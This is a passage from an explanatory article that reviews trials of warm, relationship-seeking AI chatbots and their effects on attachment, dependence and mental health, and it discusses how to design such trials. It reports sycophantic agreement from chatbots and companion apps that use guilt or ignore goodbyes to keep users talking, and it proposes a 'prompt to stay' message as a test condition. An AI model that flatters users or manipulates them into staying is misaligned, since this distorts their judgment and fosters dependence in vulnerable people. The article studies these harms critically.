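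People were most engaged and most attached when the model's relationship-seeking was set to λ = 0.5, and they liked the models at λ = 1 less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A trial that compared only the coldest and friendliest models would have missed the peak. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved like theirs at λ = 0.28. Some ordinary assistants may therefore have been fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, although a trial with five levels can locate the peak only roughly.

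In this trial, at least, the level of warmth that made conversations most enjoyable also produced the most attachment.

### Saying goodbye

People may not describe their own attachment accurately, so the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points versus 36).

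The goodbyes therefore give some support to the questionnaire, but the average difference in how often people said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not significant. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking models, but also fairly often to the coldest one. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels. Perhaps some of them had hoped for a kinder answer. Others may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so a goodbye is not necessarily a sign of attachment.

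### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). It put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month.

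The intervals are narrow enough to rule out even a modest average benefit, such as 0.2 SD, for people like the participants over four weeks. They are less informative about people who are unwell. Most participants came from the general population and probably weren't depressed, so their questionnaire scores had little room to improve.

The finding is also limited to the effects of relationship-seeking, not AI support as a whole, because everyone in the trial talked to an AI. Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long participants with people who had only one session. Those who had talked about personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who had debated politics for a month had emotional health 0.09 SD better. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who agree to a daily task for four weeks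 may have steadier lives than those who sign up for a single session, and adjusting for earlier questionnaire scores may not remove that difference.

Participants in the month-long trial were randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or policy issues, such as housing, with an AI. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 SD), though they relied on the AI more. The difference is small, and debating policy is not an obvious way to improve emotional health, but the result counts against the assumption that talking about feelings with an AI must help.

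Giving the AI a memory had little effect. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no effect on how much they liked the AI or on their health, and it made them see the AI only slightly more as a friend. Four weeks of short chats may have given the AI too little to remember. Relationship-seeking models also seemed to remember more than they did. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than the others did.

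### From an odds ratio to one person in 23

Averages can hide a group of people who do badly, so the researchers estimated whether each participant's liking for the AI and separation distress (the study's measure of wanting) rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. In the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers describe as a sign that dependency is forming.

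The main classification counts participants as showing the "dependency" pattern if their wanting rose and their liking fell, however slightly, so the 23% who fit it did not necessarily become dependent. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants overall and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411, or about 28%, would show the pattern by chance. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting usually moved together.

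The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues report that relationship-seeking models raised the odds of the pattern by a factor of 1.28, and that this means one extra case for every 23 people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To get from one figure to the other, we also need to know how common the pattern was with the relationship-avoiding models. A rate of about 21% fits the published figures, and the calculation then goes as follows:

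1. The odds with a relationship-avoiding model are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. With a relationship-seeking model they are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
4. The difference in risk is 25.4% − 21% = 4.4 percentage points.
5. One extra case therefore occurs for every 1 / 0.044 people, or about 23.

If 100 people used a relationship-avoiding model, about 21 would show the pattern, compared with about 25 if they used a relationship-seeking one. That is roughly one extra person for every 23 who use the relationship-seeking model instead, a figure epidemiologists call the "number needed to harm". The harm here is only that a person's sadness at the end of the week rose while their enjoyment fell. The researchers didn't show that the extra person had stopped seeing friends or could no longer make decisions alone.

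The figure of 23 is also uncertain. The *p*-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. That implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.0 to 1.6, or between no extra cases and about one for every 11 people. The figure depends heavily on how common the pattern is to begin with. If a stricter definition of dependence applied to only 2% of people with a relationship-avoiding model, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case for every 183 people.

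Kirk and colleagues found a stronger effect when they compared people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking model to people who had neither that kind of model nor personal conversations. The odds ratio was 1.70, or one extra case for every 11 people. This combination is closer to how people use companion apps, but the comparison changes two things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

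### What else changed along with the warmth

Because the trial assigned people to models at random, we can be fairly certain that something about the relationship-seeking models made people more attached. We can be much less certain that it was warmth, because relationship-seeking involves more than warmth. Kirk and colleagues' version even includes claims of lived experience, which an assistant could avoid while still offering empathy, regard and validation. The 6 extra points of separation distress might come from the warmth, the claims, or the two together, and we can't tell which from this trial.

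Sycophancy also increased with λ, from 36.9% of answers on a standard test at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The increase was steady across the range, but participants only used models between −1 and 1, so they probably experienced a smaller difference. Some of them may have become attached to being told they were right. On most other tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, the models between −1 and 1 scored within 2–5% of the unsteered model.

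The comparison group is another reason for doubt, because an AI that avoids any relationship may put people off, like the practitioner in the acupuncture trial who told patients she wasn't allowed to talk. The reported difference could arise because friendly models increased attachment, cold ones suppressed it, or both. Kirk and colleagues compared the two ends of the scale because users could more easily talk the unsteered model into a different manner. But someone choosing between an ordinary polite assistant and a warmer one would want to know how those two compare.

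The conditions of use were also unusual. The researchers paid people to talk to an AI for a few minutes a day about topics from a list. Participants couldn't stay up until three in the morning talking to it or have to choose between it and a friend. In everyday life, someone who feels a growing need for the AI can use it more, which may increase the need further, so the trial could underestimate the dependence that develops in ordinary use. It could also overestimate it, because ordinary users may get bored after a week and delete the app, while payment gave participants a reason to continue.

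In the trial, attachment increased but health did not improve, which is evidence that attachment can grow in people who get no measurable benefit. The result is weaker evidence against the explanation that one mechanism produces both benefit and dependence, because the participants had little room to improve and the trial may have been unable to show a benefit.

### Voices and topics

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which varied how people communicated with a chatbot and what they talked about. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to nine groups. Three groups used text, three used a neutral voice and three used an engaging voice. Within each set of three, one group had personal conversations, one had non-personal conversations and one could talk about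 anything. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

None of these outcomes differed significantly between the conditions, although the chatbots and the participants behaved differently. The manipulation therefore seems to have changed the conversations without measurably changing the people. An earlier version from March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, described effects of the conditions, but the revised analysis supersedes it.

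This trial's closest test of warmth is its comparison of the neutral and engaging voices. With about 327 people per voice, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, so it could easily miss a smaller one. A lively voice also differs from an understanding reply. Fang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the increase in attachment Kirk and colleagues found, but it is a reason not to assume that every human-like feature creates dependence.

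The clearest pattern in Fang and colleagues' data was that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Because participants chose how much to use it, the people who were already worst off may simply have had the most contact, as in the Cambridge–Somerville study.

### Imagined chatbots

Two news articles, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) and, six months later, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026), cover the same paper, so they should count as one finding. The paper is *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, which Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria published in *Psychology & Marketing*. Both articles describe chatbots whose empathy helped people feel better but reduced their interest in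 human company, which seems to be just the evidence that Fang and colleagues did not find.

Gupta and her colleagues asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and wanting to chat with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with empathy and emotive language, and half about a more generic one. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but worse social well-being, and a feeling of closeness to the chatbot statistically accounted for both. In a second experiment, 350 students imagined either a text chat or a chatbot that appeared beside them through augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real room. Augmented reality strengthened both expectations.

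The study would strongly support the one-mechanism explanation if closeness really had both effects, but the students read scenarios instead of using a chatbot, so it didn't measure actual changes in their mental health or friendships. Their answers may reflect a popular theory about what AI friends do to people. They also rated closeness and expected well-being in the same sitting, and the study randomized only which scenario they read, not how close they felt. The experiments are useful as a source of hypotheses, and perhaps as a record of what students believe.

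Some of the short-term benefit seems to be real. Chatbots programmed to respond with empathy made people feel significantly less lonely, at least briefly, in research co-authored by Stefano Puntoni and described by Knowledge at Wharton. Kirk and colleagues similarly measured a small improvement in mood after each conversation, but neither result shows that the relief accumulates.

### Kind words and agreement

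Varying warmth of style and sycophancy independently is a better way to find out which of them matters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine being in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI's reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The four combinations included a warm reply that disagreed.

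An assistant can disagree warmly, as in "I can tell how hurt you were, and I also think your brother had reason to be angry." It can also agree without warmth, as in "Your action was justified." If an experiment includes all four combinations of warmth and agreement, researchers can estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

Agreement had large effects. On a 7-point scale, people who read the sycophantic reply felt 2.07 points more in the right. They were 1.34 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 0.83 points more likely to say they would return to the AI with similar questions. The warm style made no significant difference to any of these. Its only significant effect was to change how agreement influenced people's trust in the AI's integrity.

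This experiment is some of the best evidence that tone and agreement have separate effects, since the wish to come back depended on agreement and apparently not on tone. But it tested only a single written reply to an imaginary quarrel. If warmth creates attachment, it probably takes weeks, as a person gets used to being understood. The experiment also had only about 400 people per style, so it could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 SD.

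In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The effects of sycophancy were smaller but in the same directions. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt 1.03 points more in the right, were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship and were 0.61 points more likely to return to the AI. So the effects don't depend on people pretending to be in a dispute.

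The "dependence" in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to whether people intended to use the AI again. This is different from a need that exceeds the benefit, because someone might also intend to return to a source of good advice. The study also compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, with no neutral version, because people often took the neutral version the researchers tried as approval. Participants may have wanted to return to the approving AI, or they may just have wanted to avoid the disapproving one.

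Still, the design Cheng and colleagues used is worth copying in a longer trial. Researchers could cross a warm and a cool style with more and less agreement, as that study did, and let people use the four assistants for several weeks. If attachment rose with warmth among people whose assistants agreed equally often, sycophancy could not explain the increase. None of the month-long trials described here has used this design.

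### Messages that discourage leaving

Prompts to stay or return can be separated from warmth even more easily, because they often come when the user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues studied these goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In their first study, they had a GPT model play a user on six companion platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each platform and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In some, the chatbot suggested that it would be hurt if the user left. In others, it pressed the user with questions or carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

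A simulated user can't become dependent, so this first study documents how the apps behave but not how that behaviour affects people. It does show that commercial products use these tactics, so anyone who recruits users of such apps will be studying people who may have seen these messages many times. If those users are attached to the app, researchers can't assume that the empathy in the rest of the conversation is the only cause.

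The timing of these messages also suggests an experiment. Researchers could give everyone the same warm assistant and randomly vary only how it answers a goodbye, with "Sleep well, I hope tomorrow is easier" for one group and "Already? I'll be here all alone" for the other. If the second group came back more often over the next month, felt no better and found it harder to stop, the plea would be responsible, because both groups had received the same warmth before the goodbye. If the two groups fared alike and both became dependent, removing the pleas from an app would do little to protect its users.

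## Choosing the comparison group

The same assistant can appear effective or ineffective depending on what the comparison group receives. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave 220 adults a nine-week online course and kept another 43 on a waiting list. Those who took the course finished 1.23 SD less anxious than those who waited. Of the 220, 176 also received weekly written feedback on their exercises from a therapist or an AI. They finished 0.09 SD more anxious than the 44 who took the course alone, a difference well within chance.

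If the researchers had used only a waiting list for comparison, they might have credited the feedback with an improvement that the course seems to have produced by itself. They can't rule out a modest benefit from feedback, because only 20 of the 44 participants who worked alone completed the final questionnaire.

### Waiting list

Some studies have no control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Their depression had fallen by 0.93 SD at the ten-week follow-up. But people tend to sign up for such an app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better by then without it. The study also included only people who answered at least one follow-up, and those who found Ash useless were probably less likely to answer.

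In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, anxiety fell significantly both among young adults who had CBT from an AI and among those who had it from a peer counsellor, but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than people who had received nothing.

Comparing users with people on a waiting list shows whether people do better with a product now than without it. Michael Heinz and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth. According to a summary by CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre behind the trial, they recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at four and eight weeks.

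Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes within the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the changes in the Therabot group and the waiting-list group, which is smaller than these figures if the waiting-list group also improved.

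Even that difference could come from almost anything about having Therabot, including the exercises, the daily attention, the hope that comes with a new treatment, or the warmth. People on a waiting list may also put off helping themselves because they expect help soon, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. The Therabot team recommends an active control for future research.

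### Assessment only

People in an assessment-only group answer the same questionnaires as everyone else but aren't promised treatment, so they have less reason to put off helping themselves. Their scores show how much people change with time and repeated questioning. Any difference between them and the treated group could still come from any part of the treatment.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) included an assessment-only group in a three-week trial with 147 adults. The other participants used either ChatMind, a structured therapy chatbot, or ChatGPT. On the main depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points more than the assessment-only group (0.47 SD), and ChatGPT users by 2.5 points more (0.44 SD). Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression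 questionnaire.

This assessment-only group was close to a waiting-list group, because everyone in the trial got access to ChatMind at the end. The researchers told its members not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the three weeks. A woman who usually talked to ChatGPT about her worries would have had to stop, and if she felt worse without it, both chatbots would have looked more effective than they were. This is a growing problem for any trial with an untreated group, because so many people already use chatbots for support.

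### A workbook

Comparing a chatbot with a workbook that contains the same exercises shows whether it helps to have a chatbot deliver them. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of this kind by the company Limbic. The researchers randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic's app or a digital workbook. Both contained the same CBT course, but the app taught it through conversation and also offered empathetic chat and personalised sessions.

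People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. Yet anxiety and depression fell by about the same amount in both groups. Anxiety fell more among app users who chose the personalised sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

If the app had done better, we couldn't have told whether the empathy, the personalisation or the extra time was responsible. The actual result doesn't show that empathy is useless, either. Empathy may have helped a little while another feature offset the benefit, for example if people chatted instead of doing the exercises.

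A chatbot looks more effective when it is compared with a weaker workbook. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, tested an early chatbot called Woebot on 70 students for two weeks. Woebot reduced depression by 0.44 SD more than a self-help e-book did, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Unless an e-book contains the same exercises as the chatbot, the comparison tests the exercises as well as the conversation.

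### A general chatbot

A company that sells a therapy chatbot should want to know whether the chatbot is better than the general assistant people already have on their phones. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatMind and ChatGPT users differed by 0.03 SD on the main depression questionnaire. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 SD in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 SD in ChatGPT's, so either could be considerably better.

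The two groups also used their chatbots differently. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues couldn't track how long people spent talking. ChatMind might have been more helpful per session but more tedious to use.

We can learn little about warmth from this comparison because ChatGPT can also be very warm. If both chatbots were equally warm, they would do equally well whether warmth explained all of their benefit or none of it.

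### An equally competent but plain AI

The best control for a warm assistant is the same assistant without the warmth. It should be as competent and polite as the warm version, remember as much, and be available at the same hours.

None of these therapy chatbot trials has such a control. The closest example of the method is Limbic's *Voice-based AI therapy agents build stronger therapeutic relationships than text-based AI agents* (2025), in which 30 British adults each had two short conversations with an AI, one by voice and one by text. Both versions had identical prompts, so differences in the instructions can't explain the stronger relationship with the voice version. But voice is not the same as warmth, and two short conversations can't show whether anyone recovers or becomes dependent.

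Comparing a warm AI with a plain one shows what warmth adds, but not whether either version helps users. A trial of warmth therefore also needs a group without an assistant, unless earlier trials have shown that the plain version helps.

### Human support

Human support is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether an AI could replace some of its care. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety, measured on a scale from 0 to 21, had fallen 2.17 points more among Kai users than among students in group therapy. Depression had fallen 1.99 points more among Kai users than among students on the waiting list. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the groups.

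Kai's advantage over group therapy for anxiety is weak evidence that it outperforms human therapists. Kai also beat the waiting list by 2.15 points, so the psychologist-led group therapy had done no better for anxiety than waiting. It may have worked better for other problems. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* that group therapy improved depression in a sample of 977 students with the same three study groups.

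Kai and the therapy groups differed in many ways. The groups met for 90 minutes a week, while students could message Kai at any time. Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, explains in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that Kai also remembers earlier conversations and can contact users first. Kai combined AI with human support. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a human team on call around the clock, which Kai alerts when it detects acute distress.

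Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that students rated Kai and the human therapists as about equally warm. If those ratings are accurate, something other than warmth probably explains Kai's advantage, perhaps its constant availability. But different students rated Kai and the therapists, and they may have expected less warmth from a chatbot.

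Hlynsson and colleagues compared human and AI support that were more closely matched, because both consisted of written feedback on the same course. People who got AI feedback finished 1.15 points more anxious on a 68-point scale than those who got feedback from therapists (95% interval from 3.62 points less to 5.91 points more). That interval is too wide to show that the AI was as good as the therapists. Feedback also had no detectable benefit over the course alone, so any similarity between the two kinds might be because neither helped much.

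### What the trials leave out

The table shows what each trial measured about the relationship and what differed between its groups apart from warmth.

| Chatbot or treatment | Comparison | Alliance | Dependence | Other differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.59 out of 5, from Therabot users only | No result reported | Everything Therabot provided |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT or assessment only | Not measured | Not measured | Session structure, ease of access and possibly time spent |
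| Limbic | Workbook | No result reported | No result reported | Conversation, personalisation and time spent |
| Kai | Group therapy or waiting list | Warmth and competence similar to therapists' | No result reported | Availability, memory, check-ins and group format |
| AI feedback on online CBT | Human feedback, course alone or waiting list | No significant difference between AI and human feedback | No separate scale | Who wrote the feedback |

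None of these comparisons isolates warmth, because either other things changed along with it or the researchers didn't set out to change it. Alliance ratings can't make up for this. People on a waiting list have no therapist to rate, so the Therabot team could compare Therabot's alliance score only with scores from other studies. Even if users felt as close to Therabot as patients do to their therapists, they might have improved because of the exercises.

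Pooling trials doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging results from trials with different control groups mixes the answers to different questions. Control groups in this field range from waiting lists to other chatbots, as *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* describes for trials with students. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.40 SD for depression but almost none for anxiety (0.03 SD). Benefits may also depend on the users. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a chatbot didn't help people around the time of pregnancy and birth.

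### When people keep coming back

Developers of therapy apps usually treat frequent use as a success, with some reason. People often abandon mental health apps within weeks, and an exercise can't help someone who never opens it. In week 12, 61% of Kai users were still active, which Shoshani calls unusually high. Therabot users spent an average of 6.18 hours with it and sometimes used it in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, was surprised that people would "almost treat the software like a friend".

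But people who were becoming dependent would produce the same figures, since usage logs don't show why someone keeps coming back.

Kai users in Shoshani and colleagues' trial also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, and this result is just as ambiguous. They may have felt better and no longer needed it, or begun to see human help as a poor alternative to Kai. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask users why and check whether those who still needed therapy were avoiding it.

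Engagement figures also depend on how researchers run a trial. The Therabot team prompted people to use the chatbot every day for the first four weeks, so their use then partly reflects how well they responded to reminders. In Limbic's trial, people spent much longer with the app than with the workbook but did not improve more. This could be an early sign of dependence, or people may have found the app more pleasant.

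Heavier use correlates with recovery in some studies and with worse outcomes in others. Ash users who were improving tended to improve more in periods when they used Ash more, perhaps because people persist when they feel better. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but they may have been worse off from the start. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

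### Crossing warmth with prompts to stay

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone and agreement was a factorial trial, meaning it included every combination of the features it varied. Researchers would separate warmth from prompts to stay or return in the same way, by randomly assigning people to four versions of one assistant. The table shows how each version might reply when a user says she is going to bed.

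| Style | No prompt to stay | Prompt to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Goodnight. The breathing exercise is saved for tomorrow." | "There is more to discuss. It would be better to continue now." |
| Warm | "Today was hard, and it makes sense that you're worn out. Goodnight. The breathing exercise is saved for tomorrow." | "Today was hard, and it makes sense that you're worn out. There is more to discuss. It would be better to continue now." |

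The prompt has the same wording in both styles because if only the warm assistant said it would be lonely without the user, the researchers would also be testing simulated emotion. All four versions (each style with and without the prompt) should agree with users equally often, remember equally well and send the same neutral reminders, such as "Your next exercise is ready." Before the trial, outside raters should check that the warm versions seem equally warm with and without the prompt, since a pushy goodbye might make earlier kindness seem insincere.

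The cleanest test of warmth compares the two versions that have no prompts. If the warm one reduces depression without increasing dependence, designers can probably keep the warmth and leave out the prompts. If it reduces depression but increases dependence, prompts can't be the only cause, and it becomes more plausible that the same bond both comforts people and makes them dependent. Dependence might also rise only among people who get both warmth and prompts, perhaps because a request to stay is harder to refuse when the AI is warm.

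Such a trial would deliberately expose people to messages that may harm them. Researchers could reduce the risk by using mild prompts, leaving out people in crisis and stopping early if one version did clear damage. They should also tell participants beforehand that some versions may encourage them to keep talking. A trial with milder prompts than those in commercial apps could underestimate the harm those apps do, but stronger prompts, such as telling a depressed person that nobody else understands him, are hard to justify.

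### Expectations and blinding

People may improve because they expect to. Before the trial of online CBT began, 349 people rated how credible the treatment would be with feedback from a human and from an AI. On average, they gave the human version 35.0 points and the AI version 30.0, and 74% rated the human version higher. If participants in a trial knew whether their feedback came from a human or an AI, the difference in results would therefore partly reflect these expectations.

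Hlynsson and colleagues dealt with this by misleading some of the participants, all of whom had agreed in advance that this might happen. Half of those who received AI feedback were told it came from a human, and half of those who received human feedback were told it came from an AI. What people were told made no detectable difference to their anxiety or their alliance ratings.

But the deception only partly worked. At the end, participants rated how likely it was that a human had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). The average rating was 46.5 among those told it was a human and 26.5 among those told it was an AI. Stronger beliefs might have had a larger effect.

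A trial of warm and plain assistants doesn't need this deception, because all participants can know they are talking to an AI. They will notice its tone, but they needn't know that the researchers are studying tone. The researchers can tell every participant that there are several versions and that each person will use one, and describe the likely benefits to everyone in the same words. Whoever interviews participants about their symptoms shouldn't know which version they used.

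Researchers should ask people before and after their first conversation how much they expect to improve. If the groups differ beforehand, the cause is chance or a mistake in how the researchers introduced the assistants. If they differ only afterwards, the warm assistant has probably raised people's expectations, which may be one of the ways warmth helps. The assistants should make the same claims about how well the exercises work, so that the warm one doesn't also sound more confident.

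### Matching contact time

Suppose one group talks to a warm assistant for six hours over a month, and another talks to a plain one for three. If the first group recovers better, warmth may have made each conversation more helpful, or it may only have led people to talk longer and do twice as many exercises. Researchers can find out which by giving both groups the same number of sessions of the same length.

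Strictly limiting every group to the same amount of time, though, could hide some of the behaviour researchers want to study. Prompts to stay or return are meant to increase use, and they can hardly do that if the assistant switches off after 20 minutes. Warmth may also create dependence by making longer conversations attractive.

One compromise is to schedule three 20-minute sessions a week for everyone, with the same exercises in each, and leave the assistant available for extra conversations. The researchers would record the extra time but not restrict it. This guarantees every group a similar minimum of treatment while letting warmth and prompts affect how much extra time people want. If the warm group recovers better and talks longer, a second trial with fixed conversation time could show whether the extra conversation was necessary for the better recovery.

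### How many people the trial needs

A trial with a plain but competent control has to detect a much smaller difference than a trial with a waiting list. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the true difference in SDs. The formula comes from the uncertainty in comparing two averages. With *n* people per group, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance error, is √(2/*n*) SD. Researchers usually count a result as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the formula.

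Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group. A difference of 0.5 SD requires 63, and one as large as the 1.23 SD between the online course and the waiting list requires 11. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people required, so detecting 0.1 SD would require 1,568 per group.

A trial can be large enough for one comparison and far too small for another. Kuta and colleagues planned for a very large effect of 1.24 SD. A simple comparison of the 44 people using ChatMind with the 60 using ChatGPT has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.56 SD or more, and two competent chatbots are unlikely to differ that much.

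Researchers must also allow for participants who drop out. Only 92 of the 147 participants in that trial (63%) completed the final survey. At that rate, a trial that needs 392 people per group at the end would have to start with about 626 per group. Recruiting more people doesn't prevent bias, however, if those who dislike the plain assistant are more likely to drop out.

A factorial trial can use fewer people than two separate trials because each person contributes to two comparisons. With 196 people in each of the four groups, 392 have a warm assistant and 392 a plain one, while 392 get prompts and 392 don't. The researchers can therefore test the average effect of each feature with 784 people instead of the 1,568 needed for separate trials.

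Researchers need many more participants to find out whether prompts change the effect of warmth (an interaction) than to measure warmth's average effect. Suppose warmth raises dependence by 0.3 SD among people who get prompts and by 0.1 SD among those who don't. The average effect is 0.2 SD, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is also 0.2 SD. Averaging the two estimates cancels out much of their chance error, but subtracting one from the other gives a standard error twice as large. Researchers therefore need four times as many people to test the interaction, or 3,136 in total.

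For example, in the trial of online CBT, the 95% interval for the effect of what people were told about their feedback was 9.58 points wide. The interval for the interaction between what they were told and who actually wrote the feedback was twice as wide, at 19.16 points. Smaller interactions are even harder to detect. If warmth raised dependence by 0.25 SD with prompts and 0.15 SD without them, the interaction would be 0.1 SD, and the researchers would need 12,544 people to detect it.

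The smallest version of the factorial trial, with 784 people, is also too small for the comparison that matters most to a designer who has already decided against prompts. That comparison is between the warm and plain assistants without prompts, and each of those groups has only 196 people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD between them requires 392 people in each group, or 1,568 across all four. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was about 0.28 SD or larger.

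## Choosing the outcome measures

Researchers running a trial of warmth and prompts to stay need to measure four things: how much people benefit, how well they think they and the assistant work together, how dependent they become, and how the rest of their life is going. If researchers measured only depression, they would learn nothing about dependence, even with 1,568 participants.

### Four kinds of outcome

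The table lists at least one suggested questionnaire for each part. Researchers would have to reword the ones about alliance and dependence because they refer to a therapist.

| Part | Questionnaire | What a score means |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: symptoms | Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), 0 to 27 | 10 or more is the usual threshold for probable depression. A change of 5 points is large enough to matter to most patients. |
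| Benefit: well-being | WHO-5 Well-Being Index, 0 to 100 | 50 or less suggests poor well-being. |
| Benefit: functioning | Work and Social Adjustment Scale, 0 to 40 | Above 20 suggests that problems seriously interfere with work, home life or relationships. |
| Alliance | Short Working Alliance Inventory, with separate averages from 1 to 5 for goals, tasks and bond | A high bond score with low goal and task scores means that the user feels cared for but has no agreed work to do. |
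| Dependence | Care Dependency Questionnaire, with separate averages from 1 to 7 for its three subscales | Above 4 means more agreement than disagreement. No score marks the start of harm. |
| Outside life: contact | Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6), 0 to 30 | Below 12 suggests a risk of isolation. |
| Outside life: other help | General Help-Seeking Questionnaire, 1 to 7 for each source of help | A higher score for AI with lower scores for friends and professionals suggests replacement. |
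| Outside life: coping | General Self-Efficacy Scale, 10 to 40 | Higher scores mean more confidence in handling problems. |

Suppose the separated woman's depression score is from the PHQ-9. Her fall from 16 to 10 is a real improvement, though it leaves her at the threshold. The Lubben scale asks how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and can call on for help. If her Lubben score has dropped from 14 to 9, she has fewer people to turn to than when she was more depressed. Researchers shouldn't add these measures into one score, because a large enough fall in depression would offset the loss of a sister.

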